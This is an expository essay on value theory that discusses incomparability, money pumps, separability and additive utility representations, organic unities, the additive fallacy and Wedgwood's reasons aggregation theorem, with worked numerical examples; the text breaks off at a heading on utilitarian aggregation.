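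People feel indignant if someone offers them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this only looks like trumping. If companionship were simply worth more than money, he argued, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. He thought that refusing to compare the two is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. Chang replied that if companionship and money were incomparable, neither would rank above the other, yet people who would never sell a friendship would gladly give up money to have one. This suggests a discontinuity, at least up to some price.

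Discontinuity is more plausible than trumping, but it faces a *sequence argument*. The argument starts with fifty years of the finest intellectual pleasure. A very slightly less fine pleasure that lasts ten times as long seems better. The next pleasure is slightly less fine again and ten times longer again, and so on. After enough steps we reach an immense stretch of something like the pleasure of eating doughnuts. If each step is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, this last pleasure is better than the original fifty years. Derek Parfit examined an argument of this form about populations, in which the quality of life falls slightly at each step and the number of people grows.

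A defender of higher pleasures who ranks every pair of pleasures must say that, at some step in the sequence, a barely noticeable loss of quality outweighs any gain in length. It would be easier to say that at some step the longer pleasure is neither better nor worse than the shorter one, because the two are on a par or incomparable. The argument would then fail, since it needs the longer pleasure to be better at every step.

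But it works only if the two pleasures *stay* unranked however long the second one lasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang accepts that parity doesn't usually behave like this, since a big enough raise can make one of two careers better, but suggests that it might in such a sequence. In the careers model, creativity always has a weight of at least 0.4, so a musical career at (2, y) beats A on every weighting once y is above 8. A and B would stay unranked however high y went only if the weight on creativity could be zero or arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a defender of higher pleasures would have to treat it as an open question whether lower pleasures count at all, and few people think it is.

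### Can an incomplete ranking lead to a sure loss?

Decision theorists have a practical objection to leaving options unranked. Suppose you have the better-paid legal career, A+. Someone offers you the musical career, B, in exchange, and you accept because B isn't worse than A+. Later you can swap B for the legal career at the original salary, A. You accept again because A isn't worse than B. You now have A when you could have kept A+, which is better on every weighting. If you then pay to get the raise back, you have A+ again but less money than you started with.

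A similar argument, the *money pump*, is usually made against people with cyclic preferences, who prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. It has more force against them, because they prefer each new option to the one they have and so want to make every swap. With an incomplete ranking, you are permitted, but not required, to make the swaps that lead to a loss.

Nien-hê Hsieh replies that someone who keeps switching careers has misunderstood what makes a career worth having. A career needs commitment, and committing to one may change how far the reasons for another apply to you. This is a good reply about careers, but it wouldn't cover swaps between, say, two paintings. Chang replies more generally that when options are on a par, we can create new reasons by committing ourselves to one of them. Broome objects that people can also drift into a choice without committing themselves to anything, and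 Chang accepts that they can.

In Broome's example, Jean-Paul Sartre's student must choose between looking after his mother and leaving wartime France to join the Free French Forces. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe route to Britain on Monday, then accepts a more dangerous one on Tuesday. Broome once thought the student might have done nothing wrong. He now thinks the student made a mistake, which vagueness explains. On every way of making "better than" precise, either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route. At least one of the two choices was therefore wrong, though there may be no answer to which.

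The numbers for the two careers confirm this. Swapping A+ for B is a mistake whenever the weight on security is above about 0.47, and swapping B for A is a mistake whenever it is below 0.5. Every weight falls in at least one of these ranges. But this doesn't obviously favour vagueness. Someone who thinks the weightings are equally legitimate could require the whole series of choices to be acceptable on at least one of them, and this series is acceptable on none.

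Meeting that requirement means taking past choices into account, but only when the weightings leave the present options unranked. A rule against ever accepting anything worse than what you have already turned down would be too strong, because someone who foolishly refused an excellent job should still prefer a good job to a bad one. Two people with the same options and values could then be permitted different choices because of their pasts. That may seem odd, but it is a minor drawback compared with the loss it avoids. You could also avoid the loss by picking a weight of 0.5 and sticking to it, though that would give you no reason to think 0.5 was correct. The objection shows that people with incomplete rankings need some way to coordinate their choices over time, but not that one of any two careers must be better unless they are equally good.

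### Refining the options

People who can't decide how to weigh two values sometimes find a new option that makes the decision unnecessary. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. One person's gain seems to be the other's loss, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni show that something similar can happen when one person's values conflict.

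The theorem concerns someone choosing whether to do A, which is better than not doing it on one value and worse on the other. The person thinks about A in more detail and divides it into two more specific versions. They don't know in advance how good each version will be. But on each value, their current score for A equals the score they expect it to have after this refinement, so they can't expect further thought to make A look better on average.

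According to the theorem, the refinement has a positive probability of revealing a version that is at least as good as the alternatives on both values and better on at least one. This requires the person's uncertainty to cover an open region of possible scores in which such a version exists. Roughly, they must give some probability to a whole neighbourhood of favourable results.

For instance, A might divide into working as a lawyer for musicians, with evenings free to play in an orchestra, which scores (6.6, 6.5) for security and creativity, and conventional legal practice, which scores (5.8, 0.5). If A has a one-in-four chance of leading to the first kind of work, its average score is still (6, 2). But the first kind scores higher on both values than the musical career, at (2, 6), so the person can choose it without deciding how much creativity is worth in terms of security.

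London and Mohseni call their condition mild because it fails only if the person is certain that no version wins on both values. But the condition already contains most of the theorem's conclusion, since anyone who gives some probability to finding such a version accepts that they might find one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and the probability could be tiny. If the refinement reveals no such version, the original conflict remains.

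The theorem is more useful when combined with a set of weightings, because a refined option then doesn't have to be better on both values. Suppose the best version of the legal career scores only (6, 4). It is still less creative than the musical career, but its weighted total is higher for every weight on security from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4 the legal career totals 4.8 and the musical career 4.4, and at 0.6 they total 5.2 and 3.6. A person who knows only roughly how their values trade off may therefore need just a modest improvement in their options before they can choose.

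## When can a ranking be written as a sum?

A person who accepts a range of weightings still uses a weighted sum for each one. We can also start with a person's ranking of towns and ask whether any sum would reproduce it. Economists and psychologists showed in the 1960s that this depends mostly on whether the components interact.

### Separability

A ranking is *separable* if, whenever two options are equal in some components, the level of those components doesn't affect which option ranks higher. Suppose two towns have the same amount of liberty, and the first is better because of its health and friendship. If the ranking is separable, the first town would still be better if both had the same, much lower amount of liberty.

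*Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives a formal definition, which goes roughly as follows. Divide the components into any group and the rest, and write (a, c) for an outcome with levels a inside the group and c outside it. The ranking is separable if, for every group and all levels a, b, c and d:

(a, c) is better than (b, c) if and only if (a, d) is better than (b, d)

The condition has to hold for every group of components, and it can fail for a pair even when it holds for each component alone. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, give an example from their own preferences about where to live. They always preferred a farm to a city apartment, a 20-minute drive to work to an hour's drive, and having a high-speed transit system nearby to not having one. With the transit system, the drive hardly mattered, so they preferred the farm with the long drive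 to the apartment with the short one. Without it, they preferred the apartment with the short drive.

No sum can reproduce a reversal like this. For example, suppose the value of a person's month is V = xy + z, where x is the number of concerts they go to, y is how well they can hear, and z is the number of good meals they have.

| | y = 1 | y = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three concerts, no meals (x = 3, z = 0) | 3 | 0.3 |
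| One concert, one meal (x = 1, z = 1) | 2 | 1.1 |

If f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₃(z) gave the same ranking, f₂(y) would cancel out within each column, because hearing is the same in both rows. The first column would then require f₁(3) + f₃(0) to be greater than f₁(1) + f₃(1), and the second would require it to be smaller. Changing the scale of V wouldn't help, because the contradiction comes from the ranking itself. As long as x and y are above zero, more of each component is better, so someone who checked the components one at a time would miss the problem.

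### From a ranking to a sum

Any ranking that comes from a sum must therefore be separable. More surprisingly, the reverse is nearly true as well. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in a 1960 paper, *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Suppose a ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and separable, and at least three components make a difference to it. Then there are functions f₁ to fₙ such that this sum represents the ranking:

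V = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

*Continuous* means that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change to either. The components don't have to be single quantities. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) applies the theorem to traders who care about both the goods they get and whom they trade with, and treats each trading relationship as a component.

The proof builds a scale for each component from judgements that two outcomes are equally good. We start with a town at some level of health, friendship and liberty, and call it (0, 0, 0). We pick a higher level of health and call the improvement one step. We then find the improvements in friendship and liberty that are exactly as good, so that (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally good. By separability, swapping a step of friendship for a step of liberty must also make no difference when health is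 at 1. So (1, 1, 0) is as good as (1, 0, 1), and for the same reason both are as good as (0, 1, 1). We give all three a value of 2. The second step of health is the one that makes (2, 0, 0) as good as these, and we find the second steps of friendship and liberty in the same way.

These steps might turn out to be inconsistent. A sum must rank (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) equally, since each contains three steps, but we never compared them when we defined the steps. Liberty connects them:

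1. (2, 0, 0) is as good as (1, 0, 1), so with one step of friendship added to both, (2, 1, 0) is as good as (1, 1, 1).
2. (0, 2, 0) is as good as (0, 1, 1), so with one step of health added to both, (1, 2, 0) is as good as (1, 1, 1).
3. So (2, 1, 0) is as good as (1, 2, 0).

The rest of the proof extends the rods to every level. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) wrote out much of this construction for a computer proof checker in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*. Equal steps always leave gaps, so they halve the steps, which is possible because the levels form an unbroken range. The proof also relies on continuity to ensure that the steps eventually reach every level. If any use of a finger outweighs any amount of chocolate, no number of steps of chocolate will equal one finger. Such a ranking can be separable, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

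In 1971 David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky published a version that replaces continuity with more direct assumptions. One is that enough small steps will cover any distance. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argues that their approach is better.

Luce and Suppes explain in *Representational Measurement Theory* that the functions are almost unique, since we can change the zero of each function separately but can only change the unit for all of them at once. So a ranking is enough to give us interval scales. The theorem uses a ranking of every combination of health, friendship and liberty, which contains far more information than a ranking of towns by health alone, which we said earlier isn't enough to calculate a sum.

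Broome warns in *The Separability Theorems*, a chapter of *Weighing Goods*, that the published proofs assume the ranking covers all combinations of levels, including ones that could never occur, and that this assumption is open to objection in some contexts. For example, if one component is whether Anna is the richest person in town and another is whether Ben is, they can't both be true. A person may have no view about how to rank such a case, and it's not clear that they should need one.

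### Why two components need more

With only health and liberty, separability requires very little. It is enough that more health is better at every level of liberty and more liberty is better at every level of health. Suppose someone cares about balance, and scores a town by adding its health, its liberty and whichever of the two is lower. More of either always raises the score, so the ranking is separable. But consider these towns, with health first:

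- (0, 4) and (2, 1) both score 4.
- (2, 2) and (1, 4) both score 6.
- (0, 2) scores 2, but (1, 1) scores 3.

If f(health) + g(liberty) represented this ranking, the first line would give f(0) + g(4) = f(2) + g(1), and the second would give f(2) + g(2) = f(1) + g(4). Adding the two equations and cancelling f(2) and g(4) leaves f(0) + g(2) = f(1) + g(1). The last two towns would then have to be equally good, but they aren't.

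With two components, the ranking must also satisfy the *Thomsen condition*, which rules out this kind of case. For health levels a, b and c and liberty levels x, y and z, if (a, z) is as good as (c, y), and (c, x) is as good as (b, z), then (a, x) must be as good as (b, y).

We can also see the problem geometrically by plotting towns with health on one axis and liberty on the other, then drawing curves through towns that are equally good. The ranking can be written as a sum if we can stretch and squeeze the two axes until all the curves become parallel straight lines. Luce and Suppes point out that this can be impossible even when the curves never cross.

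With three components, we can derive the Thomsen condition from separability, because we can measure the first two against the third. Suppose the person who cares about balance also values friendship, which is just added to the score. One more unit of health is then worth two units of friendship when health is well below liberty, but only one when health is above liberty. The trade-off between health and friendship therefore depends on liberty, so the ranking is no longer separable.

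### Products that are really sums

Taking logarithms turns the score that multiplies health by liberty into a sum, as long as both are above zero. For example, a town at (8, 2) scores 16 and a town at (4, 8) scores 32. With logarithms in base 2, the first town scores 3 + 1 = 4 and the second scores 2 + 3 = 5, so the second town still ranks higher.

This trick also works for x + y + xy. The xy term makes the components interact, but adding 1 to the formula gives the product (1 + x)(1 + y). So an interaction term doesn't prove that a ranking can't be written as a sum. To prove that, we have to find a reversal, as in the example of the concerts and meals.

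The trick requires positive numbers. When health is zero, the product is zero however much liberty there is, so more liberty is not always better and separability fails. This matters to anyone who thinks some goods are worthless without others.

Whether value is additive therefore depends partly on which scale we choose. Schwarz argues that we could combine components with an operation other than addition if we changed the scale on which we measure them, and that the real constraint is separability. He thinks that when separability seems to fail, we have picked the wrong components, a proposal the next section examines. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, likewise treats separability as what remains of additivity when we have only a ranking.

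If so, two people could disagree about whether health and liberty add or multiply, yet agree about which of any two towns is better. They would disagree only about how much better it is, which matters only because people sometimes have to make choices under risk.

### Why risk limits the choice of scale

Suppose health and liberty can each be either 1 or 8, and compare two gambles:

| Even chance of | Expected product | Expected sum of logarithms |
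|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) or (1, 1) | 32.5 | 3 |
| (8, 1) or (1, 8) | 8 | 3 |

The two formulas rank all the towns the same way, but the product gives the first gamble a higher expected value, while the sum gives both gambles the same one. This is because expected values depend on the sizes of differences, which logarithms change. If we rank gambles by expected value, we can change the unit and the zero of a value function without affecting the ranking, but not much else. According to Winterfeldt and Fischer, preferences can have an additive representation under certainty and lack one under risk, but never the reverse.

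Ranking gambles by an expected sum requires the strong assumption that only the chances of each component's levels matter, not which levels occur together. Winterfeldt and Fischer compare two gambles. The first gives you an equal chance of a new Porsche with a lot of money or an old Volkswagen with very little. In the second, the Porsche comes with the small amount and the Volkswagen with the large one. Each car and each amount is equally likely in both gambles, so someone who maximises an expected sum must be indifferent between them. Winterfeldt and Fischer say that most people prefer the second, because it guarantees them something fairly good.

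A weaker condition, *utility independence*, is more realistic. One component is utility independent of another if a person's preferences between gambles on the first don't depend on the fixed level of the second. This condition can fail too. If you were guaranteed a colour television, you might prefer an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50 to a certain $15. Without the television, you might take the $15 because a loss would be harder to bear.

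When utility independence holds in both directions, Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, shows that only a few formulas are possible. Give the outcome with both components at a baseline a utility of zero. Let a be the utility of a given level of the first component when the second is at its baseline, and let b be the same for the second. Changing the second component can only stretch and shift the utilities of the first, because otherwise it would change some preference between gambles. So the utility of both together is b + fa, where f depends only on the second component. By the same reasoning it is also a + hb, where h depends only on the first. Setting these equal and rearranging gives (f − 1)/b = (h − 1)/a. The left side depends only on the second component and the right side only on the first, so both must equal some constant, k. Therefore:

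u = a + b + kab

If k is zero, this is a sum. Otherwise, multiplying by k and adding 1 gives 1 + ku = (1 + ka)(1 + kb), a product. Keeney and Howard Raiffa later made these additive and multiplicative forms standard in decision analysis. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions under which one of the two forms must hold, however many components there are, and sketches a six-component application to the development of Mexico City's airport.

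The constant k measures how much the components depend on each other. Suppose having both of two goods is worth 1 and having neither is worth 0. If each alone is worth 0.4, k is 1.25, and an even chance of both or neither (worth 0.5) is better than getting exactly one for certain (worth 0.4). If each alone is worth 0.6, k is about −0.56, and getting one for certain is better, as with the Porsche. Taking logarithms would turn either formula into a sum, but the sum would no longer give the right expected values.

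### Additive, linear and coherent

Diminishing returns are compatible with additivity, though people often cite them as a reason to reject it. One commenter on Schwarz's essay objects that benefits aren't "linearly additive", but an additive function need not be linear, as the example of the town's doctors showed. If the value of a town is √health + √liberty, raising health from 0 to 1 adds as much as raising it from 1 to 4.

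A person can be coherent without adding up values. The concertgoer whose value function is xy + z has a complete and transitive ranking, so nobody can lead them round in a circle of trades. They can also rank gambles by the expected value of xy + z without violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Additive functions are only a special case of the forms in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*.

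The confusion is understandable, because expected utility theory also requires a kind of separability, but between possible events. According to the *sure-thing principle*, if two gambles have the same result when it rains, your preference between them shouldn't depend on what that result is. Winterfeldt and Fischer note the similarity to separability between components. But one defence of the principle doesn't apply to components. It will either rain or not, so what you would have got in the rain can't enhance or spoil what you get if it stays dry. Health and liberty exist in the same town at the same time, so they can easily affect each other's value. Some philosophers and economists reject the sure-thing principle, but even accepting it gives us no reason to add up health and liberty.

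Analysts often use sums anyway. Winterfeldt and Fischer say that sums approximate many other formulas well when more of each component is always better, and that sums can help people who find it hard to compare complicated options as wholes. Such people can't fully test whether their ranking is separable, because there are infinitely many combinations. An analyst can instead look for failures by asking the person to compare two options that have some components in common, then setting those shared components to a very different level and asking again. If the person's preference changes and they stand by both answers after thinking it over, no sum represents their ranking.

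## Can a whole be worth more or less than the sum of its parts?

Moral philosophers collected examples of wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts' values long before economists proved theorems about separability. The best-known are the organic unities that Moore described in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903).

One of his examples is the awareness of beauty. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value, or perhaps none. Awareness can't be worth much by itself either, because being aware of something dull has little value even when the dull thing isn't bad. Yet being aware of something beautiful is very valuable. If the object alone is worth 1, awareness alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 20, then 18 of the 20 comes from neither part.

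This example is compatible with a sum that only has to rank outcomes. A formula that gave the pair a value of 2 would get the amount badly wrong but would still put it first. Other organic unities are harder to reconcile with any sum. Philosophers often attribute to Kant the view that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Suppose the values are:

| | Not happy | Happy |
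|---|---|---|
| Not virtuous | 0 | −2 |
| Virtuous | 4 | 10 |

Virtue alone adds 4 and happiness alone takes away 2. If they contributed independently, a virtuous and happy person would have a total of 2, but the actual total is 10, which is 8 more. Happiness adds 6 if the person is virtuous and takes away 2 if not, so no sum of a value for virtue and a value for happiness can even rank the combinations correctly.

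### Where does the extra value belong?

Moore thought the extra 8 belonged to the whole. He held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, so a part must keep the same value wherever it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that if two parts have values a and b, Moore adds a value c, which the combination has "as a whole". The overall value is still a sum, a + b + c (4 − 2 + 8 in the Kantian example), but c isn't the value of either part.

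In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka (1998) contrasts this "holistic" reading with a "conditionality" reading, on which parts can change their value when they enter a whole. Happiness would then be worth −2 in a vicious person and 6 in a virtuous one. Virtue (4) and happiness (6) in the same person would total 10, with no extra value for the combination. Hurka shows that the two readings can always give the same overall values.

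The two readings can still differ about what we should be glad or sorry about. Moore thought that vice and pain are both bad, but that it is good for the vicious to suffer. If the vice is worth −10, the pain is worth −5 and their combination adds 8, punishment improves the total from −10 to −7. On the conditionality reading, the pain itself becomes good, with a value of 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this implies we should simply rejoice at deserved suffering, when a mixture of satisfaction and sorrow seems better.

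That seems right about punishment, but malicious pleasure counts against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*, Moore's account treats pleasure in someone's suffering as good in itself, though outweighed by the badness of the whole it belongs to. Many people would say there is nothing good about a torturer's enjoyment.

Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, goes further than Moore and argues that even intrinsic value varies with context. Brown sides with Moore in *Two kinds of holism about values*, arguing partly that Dancy's view multiplies values needlessly. On a view like Dancy's, we might still be able to add up the values the parts have in a particular whole. But values that depend on the whole can't be used to calculate its value, as Cullity objected about the moments of a life. Such a view also isn't additive in the sense defined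 earlier.

### Missing elements and balance

Hedonists value pleasure, and their critics value things like knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty. Derek Parfit suggested that pleasure and these other things might have little or no value without each other, and that what is good might be to have knowledge or love while strongly wanting it. Susan Wolf similarly thinks that a life gets meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects, so a project has to be both worthwhile and engaging to the person doing it. The formula that multiplied health by liberty has the same property, because the product is zero if either one is zero.

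Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, thinks these examples are weaker evidence against addition than they look. Suppose you read a poem without enjoying it while eating chocolate that you do enjoy. The combination has no extra value, because what matters is pleasure *in* the poem. Hurka argues that this pleasure matters because it is a positive attitude to something good, and so fits its object. But a fitting attitude may be valuable in its own right, so the value of enjoying poetry might just be the value of reading it plus the value of the fitting attitude.

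We can partly test whether a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts by looking at the parts separately. A prisoner without books can still love poetry, and a bored student can read it. If the prisoner's love and the student's reading each have some value, adding those values might be enough to explain the value of reading poetry one loves. People who think both are worthless on their own will side with Parfit that the whole is worth more than the sum.

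A sum can favor a balanced life if each value has diminishing returns. Hurka describes theories on which knowledge matters more, relative to pleasure, to a person who has had less of it. The same is true of a sum with diminishing returns. Suppose a life is worth √pleasure + √knowledge, and someone has 16 units of pleasure and 1 of knowledge. One more unit of knowledge adds about 0.41, while one more unit of pleasure adds about 0.12. Additivity fails only if pleasure changes how much a given gain in knowledge is worth, as in the earlier example of towns scored partly on the lower of health and liberty. If Chang is right that we compare values by what they contribute to a more comprehensive value, balance could be part of that contribution, but it would conflict with addition only if it involved this kind of interaction.

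### The additive fallacy

To find out whether something matters morally, philosophers often compare two cases that differ only in that respect. Rachels (1975) used this method in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* to ask whether killing is in itself worse than letting someone die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he walks in, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

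Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. A doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal injection for humane reasons would then be in the same moral position as one who withholds treatment for those reasons.

Shelly Kagan calls the mistake in arguments like this the *additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objects that Rachels must assume that a factor which matters at all will make a difference in every pair of otherwise identical cases. Kagan thinks this in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. But there may be another pair of cases in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If Rachels's form of argument were valid, that pair would prove that killing is worse in itself, while the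 bathtub cases would prove that it isn't.

It seems much worse to kill a stranger to save your arm than to let a stranger die because saving them would mean losing your arm. Perhaps the moral difference between killing and letting die grows with how much the agent would have to sacrifice to prevent the death. In the bathtub case, Jones could have lifted the child out without sacrificing anything, so on this view the difference would be zero.

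Kagan also asks why we should add factors and not, say, multiply them, but this objection seems less serious. The product of two positive numbers changes whenever one of them does, so Rachels's inference would still hold if we multiplied, as long as no factor could be zero. His argument depends more on the assumption that a relevant factor matters in every context than on addition.

Others dispute what the bathtub cases show. Frances Kamm suggests that it would be permissible to kill Smith if that would bring the child back to life, but not to kill Jones. Quinn accepts that what Smith and Jones did may be equally bad, but argues that killing takes more to justify than letting die, which makes no difference when neither man has any justification. Quinn compares this to the police needing less justification than other citizens to enter your home, even though an unjustified break-in by the police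 is, if anything, worse. So killing and letting die could differ morally even if Rachels is right about Smith and Jones.

### Redescribing the parts

When values don't add up, Schwarz thinks we should look for one that we have left out. He likes cycling and he likes listening to music, but he doesn't like doing both at once. The reason is that he can't focus on either, and being able to focus is something else he cares about. In the Kantian example, he suggests that the missing value is getting what one deserves. We can add it as a component worth 8:

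| | Virtue | Happiness | Happiness deserved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtue alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Happiness alone | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Both | 4 | −2 | 8 | 10 |

The values now add up. The arithmetic is the same as Moore's, except that the 8 belongs to a further component instead of to the whole.

Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how we should think about value, not as a discovery about what is valuable. If virtue and happiness don't add up, then on his view we have misdescribed the basic values. He accepts that this constraint is compatible with any way of valuing complete outcomes. For example, someone who wants to be rich and wants to be famous, but doesn't like the combination, can count not being both as a further thing they want.

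"Happiness deserved" can't vary independently of the other components. Three yes-or-no components normally have eight combinations, but only four are possible here, because a person has deserved happiness exactly when they are both happy and virtuous. The theorems about when a ranking can be written as a sum assume that every combination is possible, so they can't support this sum.

Graham Oddie avoids the problem by redescribing the cases. As Brown explains, Oddie replaces happiness with *just deserts*, which people receive if they are virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy. Virtue and just deserts can occur in all four combinations. If virtue is worth 4 and just deserts are worth 2, the case of a virtuous person is worth 6 if they are happy and 4 if not, while the case of a vicious person is worth 2 if they are unhappy and 0 if happy. Oddie thinks Kant would have ranked the four cases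 in this order.

Oddie's sum, unlike Schwarz's, has a consequence we can dispute, which is that getting what one deserves matters equally for the virtuous and the vicious. In the original numbers, it added 6 to the total for a virtuous person but only 2 for a vicious one, so Oddie's components give the right order but the wrong amounts. His method also can't reproduce some rankings. For example, no pair of independent components will work if virtue and happiness together are better than the other three cases and those three are equally good.

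### When does additivity rule anything out?

Brown argues that whether additivity is a real constraint depends on what we count as parts. Parts can be propositions, such as "she is virtuous". Brown counts Y as a part of X if X entails Y but not the reverse. So "she is virtuous" is a part of "she is virtuous and happy", and "she is virtuous or happy" is a part of "she is virtuous". A *whole* is a proposition that settles everything relevant to value, which here means whether she is virtuous and whether she is happy.

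The obvious way to state additivity for propositions is:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

This naive rule is a disaster. If Y is the same proposition as X, then "X and Y" is just X, so v(X) = 2v(X), which is true only if v(X) is zero. Every proposition would be worthless. The rule goes wrong because it counts overlapping parts twice. Virtue and happiness overlap too, since each has "she is virtuous or happy" as a part. Brown therefore proposes a corrected rule:

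v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

The proposition "not-X or Y" is the most specific part of "X and Y" that doesn't overlap with X. When Y is the same as X, the rule's last term is the value of a tautology, so in this case the rule implies only that tautologies are worth nothing.

The corrected rule lets us value wholes however we like, because we can work backwards from the wholes to the parts. Take the smallest parts, each of which rules out just one whole. Add up the values of the four wholes and divide by three, one less than the number of wholes, to get 12 ÷ 3 = 4. Then subtract the value of each whole from 4 to get the value of ruling it out:

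| Smallest part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not neither | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Not virtue alone | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Not happiness alone | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Not both | 4 − 10 = −6 |

For someone who is virtuous and happy, the first three are true, and 4 + 0 + 6 = 10. For someone who is only virtuous, all but the second are true, and 4 + 6 − 6 = 4. The other two totals are also correct. The same method works for any finite number of wholes and any values, so Kant's view and all its rivals satisfy the corrected rule. The only substantial requirement is that value has a true zero.

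It may seem like cheating to choose the values of the parts to fit the wholes. Brown replies that the values of such parts don't matter in practice. The parts are *incomplete* propositions, meaning that they can't be true without something more specific also being true. For example, whether you want it to be true that you either win the lottery or get killed depends on which of the two would happen.

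Other things have *complete* parts, which can exist by themselves. A painter can cut a canvas into quarters and hang them separately, and a singer can perform a song's vocals without the band. The values of these parts matter, and we can't adjust them to suit the whole. If a painting is good because its two halves contrast, each half may be dull by itself, in which case the painting's value isn't the sum of theirs. Brown thinks additivity is significant for complete parts, but also quite implausible. The people in a population seem complete too, since any of them could have existed without most of the others, so the total view commits us to this significant kind of additivity, which Brown's recipe can't supply.

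Brown's argument doesn't show that every sum over incomplete parts is trivial. Health, friendship and liberty are incomplete parts, since no town can have a level of health without also having some level of liberty. Yet a sum of values for these three can't reproduce every ranking of towns, because it can use only those parts. Brown's recipe succeeds by using others, such as "not both".

Brown would reply that insisting on particular components is arbitrary. Oddie's method, for instance, doesn't work for exactly five wholes, because the number of combinations of independent components is never prime. This is a good reason not to build Oddie's structure into the definition of additivity. But if we have reason to think that health, friendship and liberty are what make a town good, it isn't arbitrary to ask whether their values add up.

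### Adding up reasons

Wedgwood, in *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, defends addition for reasons to act, but he thinks we should add up the values behind the reasons, not the facts we call reasons. In an example from Shyam Nair, heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but the two together are a weaker reason because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Both matter only because of how onerous they make the run, so Wedgwood would weigh that against other values instead of adding heat and rain as separate reasons.

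Wedgwood's theorem needs several premises:

1. A reason for an action is a fact that makes it better than the alternatives in some respect, such as fairness or self-interest.
2. We can measure how strongly each of these values favours an action, and how much reason there is for it overall, on scales that rank uncertain prospects by expected value, using the same probabilities.
3. If every value favours two actions equally, there is equal reason for both overall.
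4. If every value favours one action at least as strongly as another, and some value favours it more strongly, there is more reason for it overall.

It follows that the overall reason for an action is a weighted sum of how strongly each value favours it. The proof adapts Harsanyi's theorem about adding wellbeing across people, replacing people with values. For example, suppose one restaurant has slightly better food and another is much cheaper. If, after weighting, food favours the first with strength 1 and price favours the second with strength 3, you should go to the second.

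Wedgwood doesn't require people to be neutral about risk, because the strength of a reason can rise more and more slowly as the value increases. He thinks the weights come from the agent's practical reason rather than from the values themselves, and a range of weights may be reasonable.

A believer in organic unities should question the third premise. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of both virtue and happiness or neither, and another offers an even chance of virtue alone or happiness alone. Both offer a one-in-two chance of virtue and a one-in-two chance of happiness. If these are the only values and each favours an outcome to a fixed degree, the premise implies that the gambles are equally good. But on the Kantian numbers, the first has an expected value of 5 and the second 1. To accept the premise, a Kantian has to add desert to the list of values. The theorem is therefore not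 an independent argument against organic unities, because its premises already require the list of values to include whatever makes the combination better.

Wedgwood also tries to accommodate Dancy's holism. His theorem allows the facts to combine in complicated ways to determine how good an action is in some respect, as when a promise made under duress counts for less. It also allows one value to silence another, as fairness might silence family loyalty when you sit on an appointments committee, and it allows the weights to depend on which values are at stake. Wedgwood doesn't claim that any of this happens.

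Allowing a third value to change how two others weigh against each other concedes a great deal. Reasons would still add up within each choice, but we couldn't use the weights from one choice to predict the next. The duress example is a smaller concession, because it only concerns how to score an action for fidelity before we do any adding.

### What redescription costs

Redescribing what we value can help explain our preferences and judgements. Schwarz's remark about focus explains why he dislikes music on a bike, and predicts that he might enjoy music while doing something that needs no attention. Desert would explain the Kantian judgement, and people also appeal to it when they judge punishments and prizes. But counting "not being both rich and famous" as a basic value only repeats the preference we were trying to explain, unless we can say what is wrong with being both.

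A plausible new component may still be given an implausible value. If we give happiness a value of −2 and deserved happiness a value of 8, we imply that a virtuous person's happiness is bad in itself and good only because they deserve it. We could instead make happiness worth 3, add 3 when it is deserved and take away 5 when it isn't. The virtuous and happy person still gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, and the vicious and happy one still gets 3 − 5 = −2. Because the totals are the same, we can't use them to decide which description is correct. Hurka's examples suggest that we could decide by asking whether there is anything to be glad about in a vicious person's happiness. But then we are explaining the value of the parts by our judgements about attitudes, and using addition only to record those judgements.

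Unlimited redescription also removes the main practical advantage of a sum, which is letting us work out many values from a few. If ten goods can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Ten numbers determine the value of every combination if the goods contribute independently and the baseline is zero. But if any set of goods can have its own extra component, we may need 1,023 numbers, one for every combination except the baseline. We would then have to know each combination's value before we could write down its sum, so the sum couldn't help us find that value.

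## Why do utilitarians add wellbeing across people?

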